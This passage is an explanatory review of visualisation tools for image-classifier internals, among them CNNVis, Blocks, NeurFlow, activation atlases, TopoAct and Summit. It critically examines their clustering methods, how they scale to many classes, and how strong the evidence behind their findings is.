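Loss measures how far a network's outputs are from the correct ones. The widest network has a tiny loss on its training images and a much larger one on new images, which means it overfits, or learns details that don't carry over. The losses alone don't show which layers are too wide. In CNNVis, the expert saw several neurons in the early layers with almost the same pictures. He switched to the matrix and found that many also had very similar activations, so he concluded that these layers contained redundant neurons.

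The two views support each other, since neurons with the same class averages could still respond to different images within each class. A stronger test would be to remove the suspected neurons and measure the error again, as Tzeng and Ma did with their four neurons. Liu and colleagues don't report doing this.

The other diagnosis concerns a failed training run. A second expert had changed the network's output and loss functions, and the loss got stuck at around 2.0. He had spent a long time printing debugging information before giving up. In CNNVis, he first coloured the connections by how much their weights were changing, and those below the top two layers were barely visible. He then coloured the connections by weight and saw that the vast majority of the weights were negative.

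In the matrix, whole clusters had zero activation on every class, and the proportion of such neurons grew from the early layers to the late ones. These neurons use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. For example, if a neuron receives inputs of 2 and 3 with weights of −0.5 and −0.4, the weighted sum is −2.2, so it outputs zero. A small change to these weights would leave the output at zero and therefore wouldn't affect the loss. Because training adjusts weights according to their effect on the loss, the neuron can't recover.

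A ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number, so its average activation over a class is exactly zero only if it output zero for every image in that class. Readers can identify these neurons from the shading only if it distinguishes zero from a very small average.

The expert inserted batch normalization, which rescales the values in a layer, before each ReLU so that the ReLU's inputs would no longer be mostly negative. The repaired network trained successfully and had an error of 9.43%, compared with 11.33% for the original network. The repaired network differed in both its loss function and its use of batch normalization, so the gap doesn't measure what CNNVis contributed. CNNVis did provide an explanation that the expert had failed to find by other means.

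These expert case studies had no control group debugging the same stuck network with ordinary tools, so there was no comparison of the time taken. Three of the six experts were also co-authors of the paper, and the team helped choose the cases. This is reasonable for designing a tool, but the praise in the paper is therefore weak evidence of how much the tool would help other people.

### Why more classes cause trouble

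Hohman and colleagues objected in 2019 that CNNVis did not scale to large datasets with many classes. It scales poorly because it uses the classes both to describe the neurons and to display them.

With 1,000 classes, each neuron's list has 1,000 numbers, and comparing the lists becomes less informative. Suppose two neurons differ by 8 on one class and by 0.3 on each of the others. With ten classes, the large difference adds 64 to the squared distance and the nine small ones add about 0.8 in total. With 1,000 classes, the small differences add about 90 and outweigh the large one, even if they are only noise. Neurons that differ in an important way may then end up in the same cluster.

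The matrix also needs a column for every class. At 10 pixels per column, ten classes take up 100 pixels, so several clusters fit next to each other. With a thousand classes, a single cluster takes up 10,000 pixels, or 2.6 large screens. Reordering the rows doesn't make the matrix narrower.

Classes can be grouped too, along with layers and neurons. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) present Blocks in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* The tool arranges the 1,000 ImageNet classes in a hierarchy, such as birds within animals. They point out that the matrices in CNNVis cover certain groups of neurons and aren't designed to give an overview of all responses. Blocks shows a whole layer as a heatmap. Its rows are classes in the order of the hierarchy, so a neuron that responds to all birds produces a solid band.

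This makes 1,000 classes readable, but the neurons no longer fit on the screen. Blocks typically keeps 16 positions from each channel's grid and gives each one a column a pixel wide, so a layer of 512 channels needs 8,192 columns. Alsallakh and colleagues estimate that a 1920 by 1080 screen holds only 15% to 20% of such a layer alongside the other panels.

They therefore sort the neurons by relevance to a group of classes that the user selects. The score is a low response within the group (the 25th percentile) divided by a high response outside it (the 75th percentile). A neuron with values of 6 and 2 scores 3, while one that responds equally to everything scores about 1 or less. Sorting by average activation, as in ActiVis, could put the second neuron first.

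Blocks doesn't show the connections between layers, and Alsallakh and colleagues suggest combining it with CNNVis. Their heatmaps also show real neurons like D in the example above. Some neurons that respond to wheeled vehicles also respond strongly to mammals, apparently because they detect a pose that both share. A method that puts each neuron in exactly one group has to ignore one of these responses or mix them.

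### Letting a neuron belong to several groups

*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction by clustering the things each neuron responds to and deriving neuron groups from those clusters. It handles one class at a time, so it never needs a list of 1,000 averages.

It starts with images that the network assigns to the chosen class and cuts them into about 2,500 patches of three sizes. For each neuron under study, it collects the 50 patches that activate the neuron most. It then groups these patches by how similarly they activate the preceding layer. A neuron that responds to both petals and leaves would have two groups.

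Next, NeurFlow clusters the sets from different neurons and groups neurons that have sets in the same cluster. The neuron with two sets can therefore join both the petal group and the leaf group. If the three columns of the earlier example stood for petals, stems and leaves, D could be grouped with A and B for petals and with C for leaves.

This works only if both responses are in the top 50. D averages 9 on leaves and 8 on petals, so with enough leaf patches, leaves could fill the list and petals would disappear again. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that looking only at the strongest activations is a limitation and suggest including a wider range in future work.

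NeurFlow also leaves out most neurons before grouping the rest. Working backwards from the output for the chosen class, it keeps up to 16 neurons in the preceding layer for each neuron already selected. Ideally, these would be the 16 whose removal most changes the selected neuron's top patches, but there are roughly 10³⁰ ways to choose 16 neurons from 512, so NeurFlow uses an attribution score called integrated gradients instead. To calculate the score, it raises a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in 50 steps, measures how strongly the selected neuron reacts at each step, and multiplies the average reaction by the activation. An activation of 4 with an average reaction of 0.5 scores 2. NeurFlow adds up these scores over the top patches and keeps the neurons with the largest totals, positive or negative.

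Cao and colleagues tested the selection on two image classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet50, with 50 randomly chosen classes. When they switched off the selected neurons in layer 5a of GoogLeNet, accuracy fell almost to zero, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the selected neurons preserved accuracy much better than keeping only random ones. The results were less stable when the method kept four or eight neurons at each step, and changed little when it kept 20 or 24.

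NeurFlow's selected neurons also overlap with those chosen by NeuronMCT, a method designed to find the neurons that matter most for the network's output. The F1 score for the overlap, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.72 for ResNet50 and 0.79 for GoogLeNet. This is encouraging because NeurFlow uses the output directly only in its first step. After that, it scores each neuron by its effect on neurons in the next layer.

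In a late layer of ResNet50, NeurFlow found groups of neurons for the class "bee" that corresponded to pink petals, green background and the bee itself. Most images that the network wrongly labelled as bees scored highly for petals and green background. When Cao and colleagues switched off the neurons in those groups, the network no longer predicted "bee", but switching off random neurons made almost no difference.

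The score for whether a group's concept is present is the geometric mean of its neurons' activations, each measured as a fraction of that neuron's maximum. Three neurons at 0.9 give a score of 0.9. If one drops to 0.01, the score falls to 0.20, while the ordinary average would fall only to 0.60. This helps with neurons that respond to several concepts. A neuron that responds to both petals and leaves can be active in a picture without petals, but the other neurons in the petal group should then have low activations, which keeps the score low.

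The experiments provide good support for NeurFlow's selection of neurons but weaker support for its overlapping groups. Cao and colleagues don't compare these groups with clusters that place each of the same neurons in only one group, so it is unclear how much the overlap adds. They also didn't test whether the groups help people understand a network better, and they used a language model to name the groups. Comparing 1,000 classes would require building and reading 1,000 separate graphs.

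## Activation atlases: average a million activations on a map

CNNVis and NeurFlow start with single neurons and then group them. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, do not display single neurons. They argue that a network rarely uses a neuron in isolation. They compare neurons to letters, and combinations of neurons that are active together to words. Common words show more of what English can express than the 26 letters of the alphabet do.

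Neurons can activate in far too many combinations to draw them all. Layer 4c of InceptionV1 has 512 neurons, which would have about 10¹⁵⁴ combinations even if each could only be on or off. Carter and colleagues therefore draw only combinations that occur when the network processes real images. The layer applies its neurons at 14 × 14 = 196 positions, and the 512 activations at one position form an activation vector, which describes the network's response to that part of the image.

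### Building the map

An atlas starts with one million images from ImageNet. From each image, Carter and colleagues keep the activation vector at one random position away from the edges. For layer 4c, this gives 512 million numbers, or about 2 gigabytes. Keeping all 196 positions would give 100 billion numbers.

UMAP then projects the vectors onto a flat map. *Simple Activation Atlas*, a notebook that reproduces the method with 100,000 vectors, sets UMAP to consider each vector's 20 nearest neighbours. The notebook uses the angle between vectors as the distance, so (1, 2) and (10, 20) count as identical.

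A million dots would be hard to interpret, so the next step is to draw a grid over the map and replace the vectors in each cell with their mean. With a 20 by 20 grid, each cell holds an average of 2,500 vectors. The notebook leaves cells with ten or fewer vectors blank.

Finally, the program turns each mean into a picture, or icon. It starts with random noise, runs it through the network and adjusts the pixels to bring the activations closer to the mean. The notebook repeats this 512 times per icon.

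To score how well an image matches the mean, Carter and colleagues multiply the two activation vectors neuron by neuron, add up the products, and multiply the sum by a power of the cosine similarity. Without the cosine factor, if the mean is (5, 5), an image that produces (20, 0) would score 100, while one that produces (6, 6) would score only 60 despite having the right proportions. The cosine similarity is 0.71 for the first image and 1 for the second, so using its fourth power, as in the notebook, changes the scores to 25 and 60.

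The atlas of layer 4c has animal heads in the top left corner, with fur, legs, bare ground, beaches and open water below them. People and text are on the other side. The icons often change gradually along a path across the atlas, for example from water to beach to rocky cliffs. Carter and colleagues caution that they traced these paths on the flat map and don't know what the paths look like in the original 512 dimensions.

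### What a cell can hide

As in ActiVis, averaging equal numbers of the activations (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives (5, 5), which resembles neither. ActiVis shows this average as grey circles, whereas an atlas turns it into a picture. If the first neuron responds to fur and the second to water, the icon might show wet fur even if no image in the cell contains wet fur.

An uneven mixture can hide the smaller group completely. The mean of 90 fur vectors at (10, 0) and ten water vectors at (0, 10) is (9, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to (10, 0), so the icon would show only fur.

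UMAP should keep such vectors apart, since (10, 0) and (0, 10) are at right angles, the largest angle possible between two vectors of non-negative activations. But the cells are squares on the flat map, so any vectors that UMAP places in the same square are averaged together. A misplaced vector therefore changes the icon in an atlas, whereas a misplaced dot on the t-SNE map in ActiVis can mislead a viewer but doesn't change the matrix.

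Some misplacement is unavoidable. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Snoeck and colleagues that any method for drawing data in a fixed number of dimensions must misrepresent neighbourhoods for almost all inputs. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) reports that t-SNE and UMAP maps have discontinuities, where a small change in the data can cause a large jump on the map, and that these cause severe distortions.

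Averaging makes some icons ambiguous. In layer 4c, sand and water have separate icons, and both support the class "sandbar". In layer 5b, one icon shows sand and water together, and Carter and colleagues suggest that the network has combined the two concepts. They may be right, since later layers respond to larger parts of an image. But a cell containing some vectors for sand and others for water could produce a similar icon. Checking a few individual vectors in the cell would show which explanation is right.

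### Reducing the atlas further

Carter and colleagues admit that the atlas "can be a bit overwhelming at first glance". The online viewer on Distill, the journal that published the article, offers grids from 20 by 20 to 320 by 320. The finest grid has 102,400 cells. At the notebook's icon size of 80 by 80 pixels, a full grid would fill 79 screens at 4K resolution. Some examples tie the grid to the zoom level, so readers see a few broad averages at first and finer ones as they zoom in.

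The other reductions use attribution to a class, which is calculated by multiplying each neuron's activation by the rate at which the class's score rises with that activation, then adding up the products. If a vector is (4, 2) and the rates are 0.5 and −0.25, its attribution is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. This works well in layer 5b, where the scores depend linearly on the activations. In earlier layers it is only an approximation, because a neuron's effect also depends on what surrounds it.

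The simplest filter fades each icon according to its attribution, so cells with little or negative effect on the class become transparent. For "fireboat" in layer 4d, this leaves separate regions for windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", so the network needs the other regions to tell the two apart.

Faded cells still take up space, so a class activation atlas removes them and makes a new map from only the vectors relevant to the class. Carter and colleagues usually got better results from t-SNE than from UMAP for this step, and suspect this is because the data are sparser.

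Vectors can be filtered for relevance to a class by rank or by magnitude. A filter by rank keeps a vector if it supports the chosen class more than any other. A filter by magnitude keeps a vector if its attribution to the chosen class is large, even if it supports another class more. The invented example below is for "snorkel" and uses a magnitude cut-off of 1.

| Vector | Attribution to "snorkel" | Highest attribution to another class | Rank | Magnitude |
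|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diving mask | 3.0 | 1.0 | Keep | Keep |
| Plain water | 0.4 | 0.3 | Keep | Remove |
| Fish | 2.0 | 3.5 | Remove | Keep |

Rank preserves weak background evidence, such as the water, but leaves out the fish that often appear in pictures of snorkellers, while magnitude keeps the fish and loses the weak background evidence. A user who sees only one of these atlases could reach the wrong conclusion about whether fish matter.

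Carter and colleagues also compare two classes in one picture. An icon's horizontal position shows the difference between its attributions to the two classes, and t-SNE determines its vertical position. In the comparison of "snorkel" and "scuba diver", an icon on the scuba side shows a round, shiny metal object. This icon also has a high attribution to "steam locomotive", which suggests that the network uses the same detector for locomotives and air tanks.

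### Testing the atlas with patches

Another comparison, between "grey whale" and "great white shark", has an icon on the shark side that looks like a baseball. The network seems to respond to the ball's red stitching as it does to a shark's teeth and pink mouth. To test this, Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top label changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the label became "baseball".

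They then tried sets of ten patches on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches changed the label to the intended class in about two out of five images, and in about half when they chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each image. They also compared the patches with random noise to check whether a patch worked merely by covering up evidence for the original class.

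The atlas also gave some indication of how well a patch would work. A patch of noodles was less effective at changing the model's label from frying pan to wok, and the noodle icons were closer to the centre of the comparison, where the difference in attribution is smaller.

These results show that people can use an atlas to find real weaknesses in a network. Few people would guess that adding a baseball to a picture of a whale can make the network label it a shark. However, Carter and colleagues selected the examples and tested only one network, and they note that many icons don't lead to effective patches. They also didn't compare their patches with ones chosen by people who hadn't seen an atlas, who might well guess that adding an air tank to a snorkeller would make the network label the picture a scuba diver.

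The experiment is even weaker evidence about whether the map is accurate. The horizontal positions in these comparisons come from attribution, and a patch based on one icon can work even if t-SNE put all of the icon's neighbours in the wrong place.

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, find such patches without a map. They first generate artificial patches that cause a chosen error, then search 265,457 natural images for those that produce similar activations and test the 300 closest matches. Their program found working patches for all nine earlier examples they knew of, and in most cases the patches resembled the ones people had found.

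Carter and colleagues then tested 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes. For all but one pair, they found a natural image patch that fooled the network on at least one photograph. Reliable patches were much rarer, and the best patch worked at least half the time for only 963 pairs. Weaknesses between similar classes are therefore common, so finding a few with an atlas is not strong evidence that the atlas is accurate. They expected another approach to be better for a systematic search.

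### What the method leaves out

An atlas can show only what is in its sample. Carter and colleagues generally used a million vectors but found that 100,000 were often enough. Suppose a pattern occurs in one image in 1,000 and covers 2% of the positions in that image. A million random vectors would include about 20 examples, while 100,000 would include only about two. The notebook would leave a cell blank if it contained only those two.

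UMAP and t-SNE can produce different atlases from the same vectors, and a grid with large cells can average away important features. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) points out that repeated runs can give different maps even with the same settings, and suggests combining many runs to show which positions are reliable. For an atlas, this would mean checking which vectors consistently land in the same cell across runs.

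Like other projections, an atlas hides individual neurons. A viewer who sees the icon for windows in layer 4d also can't tell what would happen if some of the neurons behind it activated in a different combination. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) partly addresses this by making an atlas for a single channel. In each cell, it averages attributions to that channel instead of activations, so a viewer can see the different kinds of input that raise or lower the channel's activation.

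An atlas takes several minutes to several hours to make. At 512 steps per icon, a full 20 by 20 grid needs about 205,000 steps, and a full 320 by 320 grid needs about 52 million.

Clustering the original vectors would avoid averaging by position on a distorted map. Carter and colleagues tried this with K-Means, a version of K-Means based on angles, and DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions. They acknowledge that the centre of a K-Means cluster is sure to be close to real activations, while the mean of a grid cell may not be. But they found the icons made from clusters worse and harder to interpret.

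A grid is also easier to zoom. Going from 20 by 20 to 40 by 40 divides each cell into four, so the finer icons appear where the coarse one was. Running K-Means again with four times as many clusters would not generally subdivide the old clusters this way. This is a good reason to use a grid for browsing, and a stronger one than its better-looking icons, because a clear icon can still show a misleading average. Carter and colleagues leave the choice between the two methods open. ConceptViz later used hexagonal cells to group features of language models.

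### TopoAct: a graph of overlapping clusters

In *TopoAct*, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) object that averaging activations on a flat map can carry the map's distortions into the averages. Their tool instead uses a method called mapper to cluster the activation vectors in their original space and show how the clusters connect.

TopoAct takes one random vector from each of 300,000 images and calculates its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared activations. It divides the range of lengths into 70 overlapping intervals and uses DBSCAN to cluster the vectors within each interval. Each cluster becomes a node. Because the intervals overlap, a vector can belong to two clusters, and the tool draws a line between any two nodes that share a vector.

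This invented example has two intervals, 5 to 9 and 7 to 11. For simplicity, two vectors join the same cluster if they are less than 4 apart or if a chain of other vectors links them, with each step shorter than 4.

| Vector | Activations | Length | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 4) | 5.7 | First |
| B | (7, 2) | 7.3 | Both |
| C | (2, 7) | 7.3 | Both |
| D | (10, 0) | 10 | Second |
| E | (0, 10) | 10 | Second |

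In the first interval, A is 3.6 from both B and C, so the three form one cluster. In the second, B clusters with D, and C with E, but B and C are 7.1 apart and the interval doesn't include A, which linked them before. The graph therefore has a node for A, B and C, with one branch to B and D and another to C and E. If all five vectors fell into one cell of an atlas, the viewer would see a single icon for their average, (4.6, 4.6).

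In layer 4c, Rathore and colleagues found a node of 381 vectors whose most common classes were "rugby ball", "Indian elephant" and "wig". One branch from this node led to animal legs and the other to human faces. The same vectors were scattered all over the t-SNE and UMAP maps, where the split was invisible.

To check that the split was real, they examined about 86,000 vectors from the surrounding region with principal component analysis, which projects data onto the directions in which the data vary most. The vectors from the two branches formed clusters separate from their neighbours. This supports the split, but the check used the same vectors that had produced the graph, so finding the split again in a new sample of images would be stronger evidence.

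The graph can also contain loops, such as one in layer 4d that connects clusters for the fur, noses, ears and eyes of dogs and foxes. The method also works for text. In layer 9 of BERT, a language model, one branch contains prepositions such as "in" when they refer to time, and another contains them when they refer to place.

TopoAct still uses averages to draw an icon for each node, so an icon can mix different subjects where branches meet. In layer 5a, the icon for a node with both birds and dogs looks like a combination of a bird's face and a dog's. But the user can follow the branches to see the two separately, or open pictures for individual vectors.

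The graph depends on the number of intervals, their overlap and the clustering distance. Rathore and colleagues warn that users may keep changing these settings until they see what they want to see. The researchers had no reliable way to choose the settings automatically and didn't know how stable the graphs would be with other samples.

In *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022) tested the sampling on a network trained on CIFAR-10. Graphs made from one random position per image branched much like graphs made from every position, which also supports using a single position in atlases. The branches remained when the images contained a small amount of noise, and similar ones appeared in four networks trained on ImageNet.

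Purvine and colleagues judged most of these graphs by eye. They also measured the purity of each node, defined as one divided by the number of classes in it, and found that purity rose in later layers. But this measure ignores proportions, so a node with 99 deer and one horse has a purity of 0.5, the same as a node with 50 of each.

Graphs of this kind can also help with a problem that Carter and colleagues could not solve, that similar features appear in unrelated places in the atlases of different layers. *TopoAlign* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) lays out two graphs together and pulls nodes towards each other if they share items. The strength of the pull depends on the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both nodes. For two nodes with ten words each, five of them shared, this is 5/15, or 0.33.

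With this layout, Yan and colleagues could follow words from layer 3 to layer 12 of a version of BERT trained to label the roles of words such as prepositions. Layer 3 grouped different uses of the same word together, while layer 12 grouped words by role. The tool can compare only two graphs at a time, and the study tested it with only five people. One of them at first thought the distance between nodes showed how similar the clusters were, a mistake people also make with t-SNE maps.

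## Summit: keep the top neurons for each of 1,000 classes

An activation atlas covers a whole layer without showing individual neurons. Summit, which Hohman and colleagues built at Georgia Tech, does show them but leaves most out. A user picks one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and sees a graph of the channels that respond to it most across all nine main layers of InceptionV1, with lines for the strongest connections.

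Summit scores every channel for every class to decide which channels to draw. The scores form a matrix of about 5.5 million cells, enough to fill 66 large screens. Summit computes the whole matrix but never displays it, and draws each class's graph from a single row.

### Counting the top channels

Summit runs ImageNet's 1.2 million training images through the network and keeps the largest value in each channel's grid for each image. Hohman and colleagues chose the maximum because a mean would give low scores to channels that respond to a small part of the image. On a 14 by 14 grid, a hand detector that outputs 9.8 at one position and zero at the other 195 has a mean of only 0.05.

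The program then picks out the strongest channels in each layer for each image. Hohman and colleagues considered keeping a fixed number of channels, such as five, which is simpler but ignores whether only one stands out or 20 are equally strong. They preferred to keep channels, starting with the largest, until their shares of the layer's total add up to 3%. A channel's share is its maximum divided by the sum of all the maxima in that layer for that image.

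In a layer of 512 channels, the two rules give these results.

| Activations for one image | Channels kept by a top-5 rule | Channels kept by a 3% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| All channels equal | 5 | 15 |
| One channel 10 times as strong as each of the others | 5 | 6 |
| One channel 15 times as strong as each of the others | 5 | 1 |

When all the channels are equal, each has a share of 0.195%, so 15 of them make up 2.93% and a sixteenth would pass the limit. In the last row, the strongest channel has 2.85%, so adding a second would pass the limit. Hohman and colleagues found that a few channels often dominated, so the cut-off typically keeps fewer than 15.

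The paper's text says to divide each image's values by their sum, as above, but its formula divides each channel's value by that channel's sum over all images. Hohman's thesis repeats both. The text is almost certainly right. Under the formula, each value would be a share of a total over 1.28 million images, so the 512 values for a typical image would add up to only 0.04%. They would never reach the 3% cut-off, and the rule would keep every channel.

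The other inconsistency is about the channel that crosses the 3% line. The formula excludes it, while the text seems to include it. This usually changes the result by one channel, but it matters when one channel is 16 times as strong as each of the others. That channel alone has a share of 3.04%, so a program that followed the formula would keep no channels for that image.

Finally, the program counts the images of each class in which each channel exceeds the cut-off. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class. If a channel that detects hands exceeds the cut-off in 900 images of tench, a freshwater fish, its score for that class is 900.

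A count can separate some channels that an average can't. Suppose the cut-off is around 7. A channel that always outputs 5 scores zero, while one that outputs 0 for half the images and 10 for the rest has the same average but is counted for half the images. But a count ignores how far a channel's output is from the cut-off, so a channel that falls just below it in every tench image scores zero, even if it is more active for tench than for any other class.

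### Five channels that had to go

Counting also favours channels that are active on every image, as sorting by average activation does in ActiVis. While exploring the graphs, Hohman and colleagues found five channels in layers 3a and 3b that were highly active whatever the image showed. Channel 67 in layer 3a, for example, responds to the frame of the picture. They checked this in more than 100 classes by eye and in all 1,000 with a program, then excluded the five channels and regenerated every graph.

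Dividing each count by the channel's average count over all classes, much like the relevance score in Blocks, would rank such channels lower without anyone having to find them first.

Removing five channels by hand deals only with the extreme cases. A channel selected in half of all images would score about 640 for tench and still outrank one selected in 500 tench images and almost no others. The project's public code, *summit notebooks*, includes an analysis of which channels all the classes use most, so the data for a correction exist.

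### Adding the connections

The counts identify the active channels in each layer but not how those channels relate to the previous layer. A channel's activation at each position depends on a sum of contributions, one from each channel that feeds into it. Each contribution forms a grid with one value per position, and Summit takes the largest value as the earlier channel's influence.

Suppose three channels feed into one that detects hands holding a fish, and the grid has only four positions.

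| Earlier channel | Contributions | Largest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scales | 0, 3, 1, 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Person | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Water | −4, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | −3 |

Scales have the most influence when it is measured by the largest value, but the person has the most when it is measured by the sum. Hohman and colleagues chose the largest value because they wanted to know how strongly a feature appears, not in how many places. Old lines in *influence.py*, the script for this step, show that they also tried the sum and a measure based on squares.

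This choice hides channels that suppress later ones. In the example, the water channel has the largest effect, but it gets the lowest score because that effect is negative. CNNVis, by contrast, averages positive and negative weights separately. A channel's contribution can also be large at a position where other contributions cancel it out, leaving the later channel inactive there.

To save time, the script calculates contributions only at every third position in each direction. On a 14 by 14 grid, that is 25 of 196 positions, so it may miss the peak response to something small.

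For each image, Summit records the five earlier channels with the most influence on each channel, then counts across the class as before. Hohman and colleagues fixed the number at five because influence was less often concentrated in a few channels. Some paths between main layers pass through a narrower layer, and Summit gives such a path the smaller of its two counts. For example, a path with counts of 800 for the first step and 300 for the second gets 300.

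The script also appears to apply the exclusions to the wrong layer. When it ranks the channels that feed layer 3b, it skips numbers 390, 399 and 412, which are 3b's own excluded channels. The ranked channels mostly come from 3a, which has only 256 channels. Channels 67 and 190 of 3a therefore stay in these counts, unless a later step removes them.

### From a full graph to a small one

Each class now has a graph with a few thousand channels and a few hundred thousand connections, still far too many to draw. Summit ranks the channels with Personalized PageRank, a version of an algorithm for ranking web pages. The algorithm models a walker moving from channel to channel, usually along a connection, with high-count connections more likely to be taken. Occasionally the walker jumps to another channel instead, more often to one with a high activation count. A channel's score is the share of time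 the walker spends there.

In a simple example, three channels, P, D and E, have equal activation counts. P connects to D in 900 images and to E in 100, and the walker follows a connection 85% of the time. If P's score is 1, then D's is 1 + 0.85 × 0.9 = 1.77 and E's is 1 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 1.09. D and E are active equally often, but D ranks higher because its connection to P is stronger.

Summit then applies another cumulative cut-off, at 7.5% of the total score in each layer. The version of InceptionV1 in the script has 5,484 channels in its main layers (layer 4a has 508, not 512). The rule can keep at most 408 of them, which would happen if every channel had the same score. The real number is much smaller because the scores are concentrated in a few channels.

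Hohman and colleagues call the result an attribution graph, a name researchers later gave to a different method for language models. Summit's scores depend only on which channels are active and which earlier channels feed them. They don't measure a channel's effect on the class's output, as the attribution scores in an atlas do.

Processing all 1,000 classes took less than 24 hours on a workstation with eight GPUs, the processors that usually run neural networks. PageRank takes about 30 seconds per class, or over eight hours in total if the classes run one after another. A single class takes a few minutes on one GPU. Since this happens in advance, users can open the finished graphs in a web browser on an ordinary computer.

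Hohman and colleagues chose the 3% and 7.5% cut-offs after looking at the data. They report that the settings made little difference as the number of images grew, which is reassuring for large datasets. But they don't show how much a particular graph changes if the first cut-off is, say, 6%.

### Finding a class among 1,000

In the graph, each layer is a row, with 5b at the top and 3a at the bottom. Each channel appears as a generated picture of what it responds to, and channels with higher counts have larger pictures. Thicker lines mean more influence. Hovering over a channel shows the ten image patches from the whole dataset that activate it most. Moving the mouse across its picture shows four alternative pictures, which can help if the channel responds to more than one thing.

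If a graph is still too crowded, a slider removes the channels with the lowest activation counts, regardless of their PageRank scores. A channel included mainly for its connections may therefore be among the first to disappear.

Several channels can also take up space showing nearly the same picture, as the people detectors for tench do. A later tool, NeuroCartography, described in *ConceptExplainer* (2022), groups neurons in a layer that are active on the same data.

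Summit draws one class at a time, whereas the matrices in CNNVis need a column for every class. Users therefore need a way to find the class they want. One way is a map that shows each class as a dot and uses UMAP to place classes with similar counts near each other. Labels appear only when the user zooms in, so the 1,000 names don't all have to fit on the screen at once.

Each of the nine layers has its own map. Clicking on a layer moves the dots to their new positions. The program starts each layer's map from the previous one, which makes it easier to follow a class from layer to layer.

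A list below the map shows all the classes, sorted by how similar their counts are to those of the selected class. Each entry gives the network's accuracy on the class and a small chart of how confident its predictions are. Users can search the list by name, or sort it by accuracy to start with the classes the network gets wrong most often. The map highlights the classes visible in the list.

The list makes it much easier to choose a second class for comparison, because the user has only 999 others to consider and sees the most similar first. Comparing the two graphs is harder because Summit displays only one at a time. Hohman and colleagues compared the graphs for black bears and brown bears by finding their common channels. The two classes shared many channels up to layer 4c, then diverged into channels for black fur, brown fur and different faces. The researchers left an interactive version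 of this comparison for future work.

### Blocks keeps every class on the screen

Blocks, the tool that arranges ImageNet's classes in a hierarchy, handles the number of classes differently, by showing them all in one confusion matrix. The matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and a darker cell means more errors. A matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 fits on an ordinary screen at one pixel per cell, but a single pixel is hard to see, so Blocks can surround each cell that contains errors with a faint halo, which makes it 3 by 3 pixels. It also leaves out the correct predictions, which would otherwise form a dark diagonal line.

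This works because of the order of the classes. Alsallakh and colleagues found that more than 98% of errors fell into two square blocks, one for natural things such as animals and plants and the other for manufactured objects. Users can read the names of large groups next to the matrix and open a group to see its classes. They can also spot confusion between classes that are far apart in the hierarchy, because it appears outside the blocks. This helped the researchers find pairs of ImageNet classes that overlap or mean the same thing, such as "missile" and "projectile, missile". They estimate that such problems affect about 5% of the classes.

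A single order can't place every class next to all the classes it resembles. For example, ImageNet's hierarchy puts two groups of fruit in different branches, though the network often confused them. The class "horsecart" is harder to place because its neighbours change between layers. In Summit's maps, it is near machines such as harvesters and snowplows in the early layers, moves towards animals such as bison and oxen in the middle layers, and returns to the machines at the end. Blocks would give it one row among the vehicles or the animals, whereas Summit recalculates the neighbours for each layer.

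Blocks shows patterns across hundreds of classes without making the user choose one, which helps users find patterns they weren't looking for. Summit is better when the user has a class in mind and wants to know which channels respond to it.

Alsallakh and colleagues also noticed in Blocks that early layers could already separate broad groups of classes, so they retrained AlexNet, an older image classifier, with extra branches that predicted these groups at several layers. The share of images whose correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses fell from 19.6% to 13.02%. They credit the whole improvement to the class hierarchy, because the branches play no part after training. But extra training signals in the middle of a network might help no matter what they predict. Training a version whose branches predicted individual classes would have shown whether the hierarchy mattered.

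For some classes, such as "zebra", Summit showed only a few important channels in the middle layers. Hohman and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, that a network might classify these images early, without using its last layers. Earlier work on Blocks gives this idea some support, because simple classes such as "ping-pong ball" were easier to recognise from GoogLeNet's intermediate layers than from its output.

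Neither paper has a controlled user study. For Blocks, one outside expert gave enthusiastic feedback, and Alsallakh and colleagues write that its usability still needs to be studied. Hohman and colleagues presented Summit to researchers in companies and government laboratories and planned long-term studies with them. The findings in the Summit paper come from the people who built the tool, so they show what an expert user can notice, but not whether other people would notice the same things or do so faster than with a simpler tool.

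### People in the tench graph

In the best-known finding, Hohman and colleagues followed the graph for the tench, a fish, upwards from the first layer. At first they saw detectors for fingers, hands and people, but none for fish or water. Detectors for fish and scales first appeared in layer 4d, and even these responded only to the body, not to eyes, faces or fins. When they looked at the training photographs, they found that most showed a person holding up the fish.

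For comparison, Summit uses the lionfish, whose venomous spines discourage people from holding it. The lionfish graph has detectors for stripes and quills rather than people, and in the last layers it has a channel for orange fish in water.

The graphs led the researchers to a real peculiarity of the training data, which they might not have found otherwise. They also concluded that the network uses people to recognise tench, but this doesn't follow from the graphs. InceptionV1 has detectors that respond to people in all sorts of pictures, and these would be active on a photograph of an angler even if the network ignored them when deciding whether the fish was a tench. Neither the activation counts nor the influence counts involve the output, so Summit could draw the same graph whether or not the network used these detectors to recognise tench.

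Two later papers provide evidence that does involve the output. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) describes a method that alters a photograph to make a classifier more confident in a chosen class. When the chosen class was tench, fingers or even faces appeared in some of the pictures. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports similar results with another method. The networks in these experiments were different from Summit's but were also trained on ImageNet, so the presence of people in a photograph quite likely raises InceptionV1's score for tench as well.

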